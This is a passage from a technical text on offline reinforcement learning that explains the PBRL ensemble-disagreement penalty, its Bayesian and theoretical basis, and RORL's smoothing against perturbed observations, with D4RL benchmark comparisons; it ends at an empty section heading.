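Osband, Blundell and colleagues (2016), in *Deep Exploration via Bootstrapped DQN*, trained several Q-functions to help an online agent explore. At the start of each episode, the agent picked one at random and followed it for the whole episode. Where the Q-functions disagreed, the agent acted differently from one episode to the next, and so gathered data where it had the least. PBRL also uses disagreement among Q-functions, but to avoid actions for which it has little data.

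"Bootstrapped" here refers to a statistical technique for estimating uncertainty. A statistician draws many new datasets from the original one, each the same size and sampled with replacement, so some records appear several times and others not at all. Repeating the calculation on each dataset gives a range of results, and their spread indicates how uncertain the original estimate is. In reinforcement learning, "bootstrapping" can also mean updating one estimate from another, which PBRL does too.

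PBRL measures disagreement by the standard deviation of its $K$ Q-functions:

$$U(s,a) = \sqrt{\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\big(Q_k(s,a) - \bar Q(s,a)\big)^2}$$

where $\bar Q$ is their mean. Suppose there are five Q-functions and two available actions, one common in the data and one absent from it.

| | Familiar action | Unfamiliar action |
|---|---|---|
| Q-values | 10.1, 9.9, 10.0, 10.2, 9.8 | 14, 8, 12, 6, 15 |
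| Mean | 10.0 | 11.0 |
| Spread $U$ | 0.14 | 3.46 |
| Mean minus $U$ | 9.86 | 7.54 |
| Minimum | 9.8 | 6 |

An agent that went by the mean would choose the unfamiliar action. Subtracting $\beta U$ reverses the choice for any $\beta$ above about 0.3.

### Two training targets

Each training step begins with a batch of recorded transitions $(s,a,r,s')$. At each next state $s'$, the current policy proposes an action $a'$, and Q-function number $k$ receives the target

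$$y_k^{\text{in}} = r + \gamma\big[Q_k(s',a') - \beta_{\text{in}}\,U(s',a')\big]$$

The values on the right come from slowly updated copies of the networks, a common way to keep targets steady. Each Q-function uses its own estimate of the next value, but the deduction is the same for all. If the ten Q-functions disagree about the value of $s'$, they will therefore also disagree about the value of the step that leads there. This is appropriate because the value of any path into a state depends partly on the value of that state.

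Bai and colleagues penalise the next value rather than the reward, which is what MOPO penalises. $U(s,a)$ is usually tiny because $(s,a)$ is a recorded pair, whereas the policy chooses $a'$ and may pick an action that nobody recorded, so its uncertainty can be larger. In their tests, penalising the next value worked best.

Even so, this deduction is very small in practice. On the D4RL walking and running tasks, $\beta_{\text{in}}$ is 0.01, which would take only 0.035 off the value of the unfamiliar action in the example. Most of the pessimism comes from a separate target for actions that are not in the data. At each recorded state, PBRL samples ten actions from the current policy. Nobody knows what reward or next state these actions would have produced, so PBRL makes up a *pseudo-target* from the Q-function's present output:

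$$y_k^{\text{ood}} = \max\big\{0,\; Q_k(s,a) - \beta_{\text{ood}}\,U(s,a)\big\}$$

Bai and colleagues call these samples out-of-distribution, but PBRL does not check whether they are. If the policy proposes an action that is common in the data, $U$ is small and the target hardly differs from the current value. PBRL always takes the states from the dataset, while RORL also uses slightly perturbed versions of them.

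The Q-functions, which together form the critic, then minimise the sum of both errors:

$$L = \mathbb{E}_{(s,a,r,s')\sim D}\big[(y_k^{\text{in}} - Q_k(s,a))^2\big] + \mathbb{E}_{s\sim D,\;a\sim\pi}\big[(y_k^{\text{ood}} - Q_k(s,a))^2\big]$$

where $D$ is the dataset. Finally, the policy changes so as to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}_{s\sim D,\;a\sim\pi}\Big[\min_{k} Q_k(s,a)\Big]$$

together with the bonus for varied actions that PBRL takes over from soft actor-critic. The minimum is one more pessimistic step. For ten normally distributed values, it lies on average about 1.5 standard deviations below the mean. Bai and colleagues consider a large penalty unnecessary here, because the Q-functions are already pessimistic. They use the minimum mainly as protection against a stray high value. Training the policy on the mean also gave reasonable results, though it could be unstable on medium-replay data.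 Using the maximum was worse.

### What stops the values from falling?

The pseudo-target is always below the current value as long as $U$ is positive, and after each update PBRL calculates it again from the new, lower value. It also lowers all the Q-functions by the same amount, which leaves their disagreement as large as before. Suppose the values for the unfamiliar action sat in a table, unconnected to anything else, and moved all the way to their targets in each round, with $\beta_{\text{ood}} = 1$:

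| Round | Q-values | Mean | $U$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 14, 8, 12, 6, 15 | 11.0 | 3.46 |
| 1 | 10.5, 4.5, 8.5, 2.5, 11.5 | 7.5 | 3.46 |
| 2 | 7.1, 1.1, 5.1, 0, 8.1 | 4.3 | 3.21 |
| 3 | 3.9, 0, 1.9, 0, 4.9 | 2.1 | 1.98 |

All five would end at zero. The pseudo-target therefore steadily pushes the action's value down, rather than estimating that value minus a margin for error. Where the value settles depends on what counteracts this push.

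In a neural network, the recorded data push back. Suppose a network cannot tell the policy's action from a neighbouring recorded one and gives both the same value $q$, while the recorded transitions support a value of 10. The error on the recorded action pulls $q$ upwards in proportion to $10 - q$, and the pseudo-target pulls it downwards in proportion to $\beta_{\text{ood}} U$. The two forces balance at

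$$q = 10 - \beta_{\text{ood}}\, U$$

which is exactly the penalised value that the method is after. The recorded transitions also bring the ten networks into agreement nearby, so $U$ itself is small there. Far from the data, the network can lower an action's value without spoiling its fit to anything recorded, and the fall goes on. The calculation shows a cost too, because the recorded action ends up at the lower value as well. Bai and colleagues saw this when they held $\beta_{\text{ood}}$ at a large constant: the values of recorded actions became too pessimistic and performance suffered.

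PBRL therefore reduces $\beta_{\text{ood}}$ from 5 to 0.2 during training, linearly over the first 50,000 of a million steps and exponentially after that. The large early penalty restrains the Q-functions while both their estimates and their spread are still inaccurate. Reducing $\beta_{\text{ood}}$ slows the fall in Q-values for unfamiliar actions but doesn't end it. The policy also limits the fall, because PBRL stops sampling an action once the policy stops proposing it.

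Finally, Bai and colleagues limit the penalty by truncating the targets for unrecorded actions at zero, which stabilises early training. Zero is a safe floor only if true values cannot be negative. If an unrecorded action would lead to a return of −50, a target of zero is optimistic.

### The ensemble as a sample of possible Q-functions

The PBRL paper interprets the ensemble in Bayesian terms. A Bayesian starts with a *prior*, a probability distribution over the Q-functions that might be correct, and uses the data to turn it into a *posterior*, which gives more weight to the Q-functions that fit the data. Where data are plentiful, the Q-functions that still have substantial weight nearly agree. If the ten networks were random draws from the posterior, $U$ would estimate its standard deviation.

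For one class of problems, the posterior has an exact formula. In a *linear MDP*, a known function $\phi$ describes each state-action pair by a list of $d$ numbers, and both the expected reward and the probabilities of the next states are linear in those numbers. (MDP stands for Markov decision process, the standard formal name for a reinforcement learning environment.) Every Q-function then has the form $w^\top\phi(s,a)$, and learning it is a linear regression on the recorded transitions. Let

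$$\Lambda = \sum_i \phi(s_i,a_i)\,\phi(s_i,a_i)^\top + \lambda I$$

where the sum runs over the dataset and $\lambda I$ comes from the prior, a Gaussian centred on zero with variance $1/\lambda$ for each weight. If the noise in the targets is Gaussian with variance 1, the posterior standard deviation of $Q(s,a)$ is $\sqrt{\phi(s,a)^\top\Lambda^{-1}\phi(s,a)}$. Multiplied by a constant $\beta$, this gives the *lower-confidence-bound penalty*,

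$$\Gamma(s,a) = \beta\,\sqrt{\phi(s,a)^\top \Lambda^{-1}\phi(s,a)}$$

which theorists had already used to prove guarantees for offline learning.

When states and actions are few enough to list in a table, each state-action pair has its own coordinate, and the square root in the formula simplifies to $1/\sqrt{N+\lambda}$, where $N$ is the number of times the pair appears in the data. With $\lambda = 1$, it is 1 for a pair that never appears, 0.5 after three appearances, 0.1 after 99 and 0.01 after 9,999. Halving the penalty takes about four times as much data. Bai and colleagues describe the penalty as proportional to the reciprocal of the count, but their formula uses the reciprocal of the count's square root.

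When pairs share features, the formula gives a *pseudo-count*, which counts examples of similar actions as partial evidence about an action. Suppose the data contain 99 examples of an action with features (1, 0) and nothing else. That action gets 0.10. An action with features (0, 1), which has nothing in common with it, gets 1. An unrecorded action with features (0.995, 0.1) gets 0.14, only slightly more than the recorded one. Bai and colleagues found this graded treatment missing in CQL.

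The proof that connects PBRL to this penalty applies to the exact posterior. Bai and colleagues take from work on exploration the idea that an ensemble of trained neural networks approximates a posterior. It is unclear how well the ensemble's spread tracks missing data in large networks.

### When a penalty is large enough

A penalty protects against error only if it is at least as large as the error. Jin, Yang and Wang (2020), in *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?*, made this precise for episodes of $H$ steps with rewards between 0 and 1. Write $B_h V$ for the true expected reward at step $h$ plus the expected value of the next state, and $\hat B_h V$ for the estimate from the data. The penalties $\Gamma_1, \dots, \Gamma_H$ form a *ξ-uncertainty quantifier* if, with probability at least $1-\xi$ over the collection of the dataset,

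$$\big|\hat B_h \hat V_{h+1}(s,a) - B_h \hat V_{h+1}(s,a)\big| \le \Gamma_h(s,a)$$

for all states, actions and steps at once. With $\xi = 0.05$, there is at most a 5 per cent chance that the error exceeds the penalty anywhere, including at pairs that the dataset does not contain.

Their algorithm, *pessimistic value iteration*, works backwards from the last step. At each step it estimates $\hat B_h\hat V_{h+1}$, subtracts $\Gamma_h$, cuts the result off at zero and at the most that the remaining steps could earn, and picks the action with the highest value. If the penalties are a ξ-uncertainty quantifier, then with the same probability the resulting policy $\hat\pi$ satisfies

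$$V^*(s_1) - V^{\hat\pi}(s_1) \;\le\; 2\sum_{h=1}^{H}\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}\big[\Gamma_h(s_h,a_h)\big]$$

where $V^*$ is the best achievable value and $\pi^*$ the optimal policy. The penalised estimate of a step is never above the truth and at most $2\Gamma_h$ below it, so the argument about the bandit arms carries over. The sum follows the optimal policy, so single-policy coverage is again enough. MOPO's theorem has the same form, except that it adds up the errors along a path through the learned model.

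Jin and colleagues also proved that in linear MDPs no algorithm can improve on this result in the worst case by more than factors that depend on $d$ and $H$, but those factors are large. Their proof sets $\beta$ to $dH$ times a constant and the square root of a logarithm. A table with ten states and two actions has $d = 20$, so with $H = 10$ and the constant and logarithm left out, $\beta$ is 200. Even if the data contain every pair on the optimal path 9,999 times at each step, the penalty is 2 per step, while the reward is at most 1. The bound on the loss is then 40, while the return cannot exceed 10. PBRL's tuned values of $\beta$ are far smaller than the theory requires, as is MOPO's $\lambda$.

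### Theorem 1 and the conditions PBRL does not meet

In the linear theory, the term $\lambda I$ keeps the estimates sensible where there are no data. It corresponds to an *L2 penalty*, which discourages large weights. Bai and colleagues found that this penalty does not control neural networks well enough, and they offer the sampled actions as a replacement. In a linear regression, adding made-up samples to the dataset adds the matrix

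$$\Lambda_{\text{ood}} = \sum_j f_j f_j^\top$$

to $\Lambda$, where $f_j$ is the list of features of the $j$-th added sample. This matrix can do the job of $\lambda I$. Their Theorem 1 gives conditions under which the result is sound. Suppose that the environment is a linear MDP, that $\Lambda_{\text{ood}} \succeq \lambda I$, and that the target for every added sample is its true value, $B V_{t+1}(s^{\text{ood}},a^{\text{ood}})$. Then the lower-confidence-bound penalty is a ξ-uncertainty quantifier for $\beta$ of order $T\sqrt{d}\,\log(T/\xi)$, where $T$ is the length of an episode.

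PBRL cannot use the ideal target, because computing it would require knowing what happens after an action that nobody took, so it uses $Q - \beta U$ instead. In the proof, part of the error comes from noise in the recorded outcomes, and the penalty covers it. The rest comes from wrong targets on the added samples, and it disappears only if those targets are exactly right. Bai and colleagues argue that $Q$ should be close to the true value once training has made the Bellman error small. But PBRL can measure that error only on recorded pairs, and the added samples matter where there are no recorded pairs.

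The condition $\Lambda_{\text{ood}} \succeq \lambda I$ requires the added samples to be *isotropic*, or spread over every direction in feature space. Random states and random actions would achieve this. PBRL instead takes its states from the dataset, because generating random ones takes more computation, and its actions from the current policy. Bai and colleagues consider these samples isotropic enough because the method performs well. But if the policy settles on one preferred action in each state, the samples will become less and less varied.

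### What is not Bayesian about the program

In *Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Osband, Aslanides and Cassirer (2018) proved that a simple procedure produces exact draws from the posterior for linear regression with Gaussian noise. For each draw, the procedure adds fresh random noise to every target, samples a random function from the prior, and fits a second function, with an L2 penalty, so that the sum of the two functions matches the noisy data. The noise makes the draws vary as much as the data allow, and the function sampled from the prior makes them vary where there are no data.

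PBRL omits the noise and trains all ten networks on the same batches, without resampling the dataset. The original work on exploration also shared data this way. Osband and colleagues found that on Atari games it made little difference how much of the data the Q-functions shared, a result they called strange, and they gave every Q-function all of it to save computing time. PBRL's networks differ because they start from different random weights, which act as an informal prior whose content nobody designed.

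The prior matters more than the resampling for actions missing from the data. *Bayesian Neural Networks via Dirichlet Process Priors on the Data-Generating Distribution* (Vashishtha, 2026) describes a Bayesian version of the bootstrap as the limiting case in which the prior has no weight. This bootstrap can only reweight existing observations, so it adds nothing in regions without any. If every recorded reward is zero, all the Q-functions may learn to predict zero everywhere. An online agent would then have no incentive to explore. In PBRL, the same agreement would remove the penalty.

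A variant called PBRL-Prior adds the missing random function. Each Q-function is the sum of a trainable network and a second network of the same design, whose random weights stay fixed. Near the data, the trainable networks learn to cancel the differences between the fixed ones. Elsewhere, the differences remain and keep $U$ high. PBRL-Prior still adds no noise to the targets, so it follows the recipe more closely, but not fully.

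PBRL also departs from the Bayesian interpretation by putting the penalty inside the targets. A sample from the posterior would be one internally consistent estimate of the true Q-function. In PBRL, each target is reduced according to the disagreement of the whole ensemble, so the networks learn pessimistic values, and $U$ measures the spread of those values.

Ghasemipour, Gu and Nachum (2022) show in *Why So Pessimistic?* that this kind of design can turn the intended penalty into a bonus. They proved this for ensembles of very wide networks that all train on one shared target, the mean minus the standard deviation. It can happen because lowering a function in one place can raise it in another. For example, if a straight line passes through two points and we lower the right-hand one, the line rises to the left of the other. In 221 of 1,000 random simulations with linear models, some action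 received a bonus. Their own method, MSG, trains each Q-function on its own unpenalised target and subtracts the standard deviation only when it updates the policy. On difficult maze tasks from D4RL, MSG did well, while versions with shared pessimistic targets failed completely.

PBRL lies between these designs. Each Q-function keeps its own estimate of the next value, which preserves disagreement. However, the shared deduction passes through the same fitting process and could in principle shift the values in the wrong direction. With $\beta_{\text{in}}$ at 0.01, the effect is probably small.

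### Does the spread rise away from the data?

Bai and colleagues checked this during training on two datasets for the Walker2d robot. At the recorded states, they compared the spread $U$ for five kinds of action: the recorded action, the recorded action with a little random noise, the recorded action with a lot of noise, a completely random action, and the policy's own choice. The spread was smallest for recorded actions, slightly larger with a little noise, and large for heavy noise and random actions. The policy's choices had values close to those of the recorded actions, with no sign of runaway overestimates.

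The method depends on this pattern, and this test is better evidence for it than the two-dimensional toy problem. However, the test covers only unfamiliar actions, and a robot that has strayed from the data also encounters unfamiliar states.

### Results on D4RL in 2022

Over 15 datasets for the three simulated robots, PBRL had an average normalised score of 74.4 and PBRL-Prior 76.7. CQL scored 67.4 and TD3+BC 67.6. MOPO, which Bai and colleagues ran again with its default settings, scored 53.3. They used a newer version of the datasets than the original MOPO experiments, so its scores here differ from the 2020 ones. The averages over the three robots show where PBRL gained:

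| Dataset | MOPO | TD3+BC | PBRL | PBRL-Prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 18.9 | 7.0 | 15.3 | 17.8 |
| Medium | 50.9 | 63.8 | 74.3 | 76.7 |
| Medium-replay | 58.5 | 62.4 | 74.5 | 78.8 |
| Medium-expert | 69.4 | 99.6 | 104.4 | 104.9 |
| Expert | 68.7 | 104.9 | 103.7 | 105.1 |

On expert data, PBRL had no advantage over TD3+BC. Its lead came mostly from mediocre and mixed data, where a policy can gain more by departing from the recorded behaviour. MOPO still scored far higher than PBRL on some datasets, such as HalfCheetah medium (73.1 against 57.9) and medium-replay (69.2 against 45.1). The fixed random networks raised PBRL's average score by only about two points, but made results more consistent between training runs.

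Bai and colleagues also tested PBRL on the simulated hand, with much smaller penalties ($\beta_{\text{in}} = 0.0001$ and $\beta_{\text{ood}} = 0.01$). PBRL averaged 46.8 over 12 datasets, compared with 40.3 for CQL and 36.7 for behaviour cloning. However, CQL did better on all four datasets of human demonstrations, where PBRL scored 35.4 at twirling a pen and less than 1 at each of hammering a nail, opening a door and moving a ball. Bai and colleagues point out that different people solve a task differently, and that their decisions may depend on information missing from the recorded state.

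Training PBRL took 52 seconds per thousand steps, compared with 30 for CQL. Its ten Q-functions brought the number of parameters to 1.52 million, compared with 0.42 million for CQL.

### Which parts of PBRL matter?

PBRL performed poorly without the sampled actions, even though it still penalised the recorded targets. Sampling two actions per state improved performance greatly, and sampling five or ten made little further difference. The size of the ensemble mattered less. Ensembles of six, eight and ten Q-functions reached similar final scores, although training was steadier with more.

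The best constant $\beta_{\text{ood}}$ was 1.0 on medium datasets, which come from a single policy and cover few actions, while 0.1 and 0.01 did reasonably well on medium-replay datasets, which cover many more actions. The declining schedule worked well on both. Any $\beta_{\text{in}}$ from 0.0001 to 0.01 worked well, and its value hardly mattered on medium data. As with MOPO, this tuning relied on a simulator.

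The PBRL paper also tests a pseudo-target of zero, which would amount to a Gaussian prior in a linear MDP. With neural networks, this pulled the values of all actions towards zero, including recorded ones, and scores fell.

Finally, they removed the sampled actions and tried three standard ways of constraining the network instead: an L2 penalty, spectral normalisation (which limits how sharply a network's output can change), and starting weights chosen to make the initial values low. None gave reasonable performance. On medium-replay data, spectral normalisation and low starting values brought some improvement early in training, but it soon disappeared.

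## What does RORL add for perturbed observations?

*RORL* (robust offline reinforcement learning; Yang, Bai and colleagues, 2022) extends PBRL to handle small errors in the state the agent observes. MOPO and PBRL both assume that the agent observes the true state, but on a real robot, a sensor may drift or an attacker may tamper with the readings. Even a small error can turn a familiar position into an observation unlike any in the dataset.

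"Robust" here means only that the policy's return holds up when each observation is wrong by no more than a fixed amount. RORL has no safety cost and no constraint, so a policy that is robust in this sense may still enter a forbidden state.

### How a small error changes the action

*Off-Policy Actor-Critic for Adversarial Observation Robustness* (2025) sets out the formal setting, a *state-adversarial MDP*. The environment moves between true states $s$ as usual, but an adversary shows the agent a perturbed state $\hat s$, and the policy acts on that. In RORL, the adversary may shift each sensor reading by up to $\epsilon$. Yang and colleagues first rescale every reading to a standard deviation of 1 across the dataset, so $\epsilon = 0.1$ means that all the readings can be off by up to a tenth of a standard deviation at once.

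According to *Robust off-policy Reinforcement Learning via Soft Constrained Adversary* (2024), earlier work proved that the return lost to such an adversary is bounded by how much the policy changes between the true and the perturbed state. A policy that acts almost the same throughout the $\epsilon$-ball around $s$ can therefore lose little return.

Offline training alone does not produce a policy that withstands perturbed observations. Yang and colleagues tested CQL after training it on the medium dataset for the Walker2d robot. For each recorded state, they searched the ball of radius $\epsilon$ around it for the observation that changed the policy's action distribution most, then computed CQL's value for the recorded action at that observation. As $\epsilon$ rose from 0.05 to 0.1 and 0.14, these values moved further from those at the recorded states, and even tiny perturbations reduced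 the robot's return significantly. CQL's training adjusts values only at recorded states and does not limit how steeply the network's output changes between them. Adding a smoothing loss made the values change more gradually and the return fall much less, especially under large perturbations.

### Three kinds of training pair

RORL trains ten Q-functions and applies a different loss to each of three kinds of state-action pair:

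| State | Action | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded, $s$ | Recorded, $a$ | Distance from the ordinary target |
| Perturbed, $\hat s$ | Recorded, $a$ | Difference from the value at $s$ |
| Perturbed, $\hat s$ | Policy's own choice, $\hat a$ | Penalty for disagreement |

For recorded pairs, all ten Q-functions share the target

$$y = r + \gamma \min_k Q_k(s',a')$$

plus soft actor-critic's bonus for varied actions. This is the target of SAC-N, a method that An, Moon and colleagues introduced in *Uncertainty-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning with Diversified Q-Ensemble* (2021). SAC-N is soft actor-critic with $N$ Q-functions and no other offline machinery. Taking the minimum is its only uncertainty penalty, so the only way to strengthen the penalty is to add networks, and this is expensive. If the values are normally distributed, going from ten networks to 500 only about doubles the minimum's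 average distance below the mean.

The same paper introduced EDAC, which needs fewer networks. EDAC adds a loss that makes the slopes of the Q-functions differ, so their values spread apart faster as actions move away from the recorded ones.

For a perturbed state with the recorded action, RORL compares two values of the same Q-function, $\delta = Q_k(\hat s,a) - Q_k(s,a)$. The *smoothness loss* is

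$$L_{\text{smooth}} = \max_{\hat s}\big[(1-\tau)\,\max(\delta,0)^2 + \tau\,\min(\delta,0)^2\big]$$

with $\tau = 0.2$. Suppose the value at the recorded state is 10, and RORL samples three perturbed states:

| Value at $\hat s$ | $\delta$ | Weight | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | +2 | 0.8 | 3.2 |
| 8 | −2 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| 7 | −3 | 0.2 | 1.8 |

RORL trains on the perturbed state valued at 12, even though 7 is further from 10. A low value would have to be below 6 to count for more than the 12 does. The weights differ because the policy may favour actions whose values are too high, whereas values that are too low do little harm offline. On Walker2d, setting $\tau$ to 0 gave poor results and led to overestimates at recorded state-action pairs, while setting it to 0.5 or 1.0 did worse than leaving this loss out.

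RORL applies PBRL's pseudo-target to perturbed states paired with the policy's own actions. This target is the current value minus $\beta$ times the ensemble's spread. PBRL uses it only at recorded states, so RORL extends the penalty to unfamiliar states close to the data. As in PBRL, $\beta$ usually declines during training, for example from 2 to 0.1 on Hopper's medium dataset.

The policy has a smoothness term of its own. It maximises the same quantity as PBRL's policy, minus

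$$c_P \max_{\hat s} D_J\big(\pi(\cdot|s),\, \pi(\cdot|\hat s)\big)$$

where $D_J$, the Jeffreys divergence, measures how far apart two action distributions are, and $c_P$ sets the strength of the term. If both distributions are Gaussian with the same standard deviation, $D_J$ is half the squared distance between their means, measured in standard deviations. A perturbation that moves the preferred torque by two standard deviations gives $D_J = 2$.

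Finding the exact worst perturbation would be slow, so in each case RORL samples 10 or 20 points in the ball and takes the worst. A version that searched with gradients took more than twice as long to train and gave very similar results.

### Why smoothing needs a penalty beside it

Smoothing can wrongly extend the value of a recorded state to nearby states. Suppose the data include a walking robot leaning forward as far as it can without falling, and this state has a value of 10. If the robot leaned slightly further, it would fall, so the true value there is 0. If the network's value for the unsafe posture is 3, then $\delta$ is −7 and the loss is 0.2 × 49 = 9.8, so training pulls the value up towards 10. The smaller weight on low values slows this but does not prevent it.

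The observation $\hat s$ may be a faulty reading of the safe posture, in which case 10 is the right value for the recorded action, or it may be a correct reading of the unsafe posture. The network receives the same numbers in both cases, so it can output only one value for that action. The penalty accounts for the second case by lowering values where the ten Q-functions disagree.

Yang and colleagues also tried smoothing without this penalty on two other methods. EDAC with smoothing did slightly better than plain EDAC against large perturbations but significantly worse overall. The other method was IQL (implicit Q-learning), an offline method with no large ensemble. With smoothing, IQL became slightly more robust on Walker2d and Hopper and hardly changed on HalfCheetah. Smoothing had clearly helped CQL. CQL has its own penalty on unseen actions, but EDAC is pessimistic too, so these tests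 do not show when smoothing is safe to use alone.

### What smoothing contributes in a linear MDP

PBRL's theory assumes that the out-of-distribution samples it generates cover every direction in feature space ($\Lambda_{\text{ood}} \succeq \lambda I$). Yang and colleagues consider this unachievable in practice because the samples all come from near the data. They show that the smoothness loss can serve the same purpose.

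In a linear MDP, $Q(s,a) = w^\top\phi(s,a)$, so the squared difference between the values at $\hat s$ and $s$ is $(w^\top z)^2$, where $z = \phi(\hat s,a) - \phi(s,a)$. A regression sample with features $z$ and a target of zero would have exactly this loss. With $n$ perturbed versions of each recorded state, smoothing therefore adds the matrix

$$\Lambda_{\text{diff}} = \sum_i \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} z_{ij}\, z_{ij}^\top$$

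to the one PBRL already has. RORL's Theorem 1 states that $\Lambda_{\text{diff}}$ is positive definite, meaning that it covers every direction, if the differences $z_{ij}$ for at least one recorded pair have full rank. Full rank means that they span all $d$ dimensions of the feature space.

In the simplest case, where the features are the sensor readings and each reading varies independently, $\Lambda_{\text{diff}}$ is about $\tfrac{1}{3}m\epsilon^2 I$ for $m$ recorded pairs, or about $33I$ for a million pairs and $\epsilon = 0.01$. But the condition would fail if the features were the sensor readings followed by the motor torques, because smoothing leaves the action unchanged, so every $z$ would be zero in the torque coordinates. Yang and colleagues argue that a neural network's features are random and nonlinear enough to meet the condition in general, but they do not prove it.

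A larger matrix means a smaller lower-confidence-bound penalty. If PBRL's matrix has the value 4 in some direction and smoothing adds 5, the penalty in that direction falls from $\beta/\sqrt4 = 0.5\beta$ to $\beta/\sqrt9 \approx 0.33\beta$. The bound on the policy's loss adds up these penalties along the optimal path, so RORL's bound is tighter than PBRL's.

However, the penalty shrinks because smoothing assumes that neighbouring states have nearly the same value, not because there is any new evidence about the environment. Where this assumption is false, as with the leaning robot, the estimate is biased. The proof includes a term for this bias but treats it as roughly zero because RORL makes the learned values smooth, even though the true values may still change abruptly. The proof also keeps PBRL's assumption that the target for every made-up sample is its true value. Finally, the bound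 applies to the return when observations are correct, so it gives no guarantee under attack.

### Scores with accurate observations

In 2022, RORL had the best average on the 15 standard D4RL datasets for the three simulated robots. It scored 85.7, compared with 74.4 for PBRL and 82.9 for EDAC. The averages over the three robots were:

| Dataset | PBRL | SAC-10 | EDAC | RORL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
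| Random | 15.3 | 18.8 | 23.4 | 27.1 |
| Medium | 74.3 | 37.5 | 86.7 | 91.3 |
| Medium-replay | 74.5 | 85.2 | 83.1 | 85.0 |
| Medium-expert | 104.4 | 76.6 | 110.6 | 113.9 |
| Expert | 103.7 | 35.7 | 110.7 | 111.1 |

SAC-10 is SAC-N with ten Q-functions. It matched RORL on the varied medium-replay data but failed on several narrower datasets. On Hopper's medium dataset it scored 0.8, while RORL scored 104.8. EDAC's figures come from its own paper, which used up to 50 networks for Hopper. Yang and colleagues measured an average of 71.2 for EDAC with ten networks.

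The comparison with PBRL is less direct because RORL trained for three million steps, whereas PBRL's experiments used one million. On HalfCheetah, Yang and colleagues found that the minimum over ten Q-functions was pessimistic enough, so they switched off the penalty at perturbed states. This makes RORL the same as SAC-10 with smoothing there, and it scored within two points of SAC-10 on every HalfCheetah dataset.

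RORL's lead also did not extend to the simulated hand. It averaged 41.0 across those 12 datasets, below PBRL's 46.8 and about the same as CQL's average. On the four datasets of human demonstrations, RORL scored 33.7 at twirling a pen and less than 4 on each of the other three tasks.

RORL needed several changes for AntMaze, where a four-legged robot is rewarded only for reaching the goal of a maze. Yang and colleagues gave each Q-function its own target, as Ghasemipour and colleagues had recommended, instead of a shared target based on the Q-functions' minimum. They also added a behavior-cloning term to the policy's loss early in training. This version averaged 65.1, compared with 63.0 for IQL, but on one of the largest mazes it scored 16.3 while IQL scored 39.6.

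RORL took 29.6 seconds to run a thousand training steps on a single GPU, compared with 103.0 for PBRL, 32.4 for CQL, 17.9 for EDAC and 12.7 for SAC-10. RORL does more work per step than PBRL, so it is faster because of more efficient code, mainly because it runs the ten Q-functions in parallel.

### Scores under attack

For the tests with perturbed observations, Yang and colleagues trained RORL again with larger perturbations, from 0.01 to 0.07, on the medium dataset for each robot. They then attacked the finished policies with perturbations of up to 0.3. They used three kinds of attack:

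- *Random* picks any point in the ball.
- *Action diff* picks the observation that changes the policy's action distribution most.
- *Min Q* picks the observation that leads the policy to the action with the lowest estimated value in the true state.

Action diff and min Q each had a weaker version, which chose the best of 50 random points, and a stronger one, which improved 20 starting points over ten gradient steps. The *robust score* is the average normalised score over all perturbation sizes from 0 to 0.3. For Walker2d, with ten Q-functions in each method, the scores were:

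| Attack | RORL | EDAC | SAC-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 94.1 | 95.1 | 48.2 |
| Action diff | 91.0 | 68.3 | 37.0 |
| Action diff, with gradients | 56.9 | 37.2 | 23.0 |
| Min Q | 71.0 | 62.1 | 29.2 |
| Min Q, with gradients | 43.3 | 35.9 | 18.5 |
| Average | 71.2 | 59.7 | 31.2 |

RORL has an advantage on Walker2d only against deliberate attacks. EDAC did just as well there under random errors, which are more like ordinary sensor noise. On HalfCheetah, EDAC and SAC-10 both scored slightly higher than RORL under random errors. RORL had a clear lead under random errors only on Hopper, where it scored 84.8 to EDAC's 72.2. Averaged over all five attacks, RORL scored 60.7 to EDAC's 49.9 on Hopper and 43.6 to 40.0 on HalfCheetah.

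The min Q attacker uses the attacked agent's own Q-functions, which puts RORL at a disadvantage because smooth Q-values make the most damaging perturbation easier to find. When Yang and colleagues instead attacked RORL and EDAC using each other's Q-functions, RORL's lead under the largest min Q attack on Walker2d grew from 37.3 to 51.2 points.

They also removed one part of RORL at a time and repeated the Walker2d attacks:

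| Version | Average robust score |
|---|---|
| Full RORL | 71.2 |
| Without smoothing of values | 68.7 |
| Without smoothing of the policy | 65.3 |
| Penalty only at recorded states | 52.4 |
| No penalty | 45.2 |

The penalty matters most, and much of its benefit comes from applying it at perturbed states. Smoothing the values matters least, and its weight in the total loss is only 0.0001, compared with 0.5 for the penalty in this experiment.

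The version with no penalty is SAC-10 with both kinds of smoothing, and it scored 14 points higher than SAC-10 alone. Smoothing therefore helped even without a penalty to lower values at perturbed states. This experiment shows that RORL needs the penalty to perform well, but not that smoothing without a penalty spreads false high values. The loss of performance in EDAC is better evidence for that.

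### Errors larger than the ball

RORL prepares a policy for small errors around familiar states. Yang and Xu (2024) point out in *DMBP* that the benefit of smoothing may fade quickly as the noise grows, especially in tasks with many sensors and joints. Their method leaves the policy unchanged and corrects its input with a diffusion model, a network trained to remove noise step by step. The model estimates the true state from the noisy observation, the last action and the earlier estimates. It can also fill in readings from sensors that have stopped working.

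*Forecasting in Offline Reinforcement Learning for Non-stationary Environments* (Ada, Martius and colleagues, 2025) tests RORL on a harder kind of error. The agent moves through a large maze with a position sensor that is off by a constant amount for a whole episode. The amount changes between episodes and follows real-world time series. The sensor may therefore place the agent in a different part of the maze throughout an episode.

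The paper's own method, FORL, forecasts the offset from past episodes and combines the forecast with clues from the current one. For example, an agent that moves north three times and then hits a wall must have started three steps south of a wall. The table gives normalised scores averaged over five time series, and includes Diffusion-QL, an offline method whose policy is a diffusion model.

| Policy | Alone | With the forecast offset subtracted | With FORL |
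|---|---|---|---|
| TD3+BC | 3.0 | 8.9 | 34.4 |
| Diffusion-QL | 3.5 | 7.1 | 38.8 |
| RORL | 2.8 | 21.6 | 71.9 |

On its own, RORL was no better than methods with no protection against observation errors. Once FORL had corrected most of the error, RORL scored about twice as high as the other methods. This fits RORL's design for small errors, since the errors left after correction are smaller. RORL may also have learned a better policy for this maze.

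### Stronger attacks, changed dynamics and corrupted data

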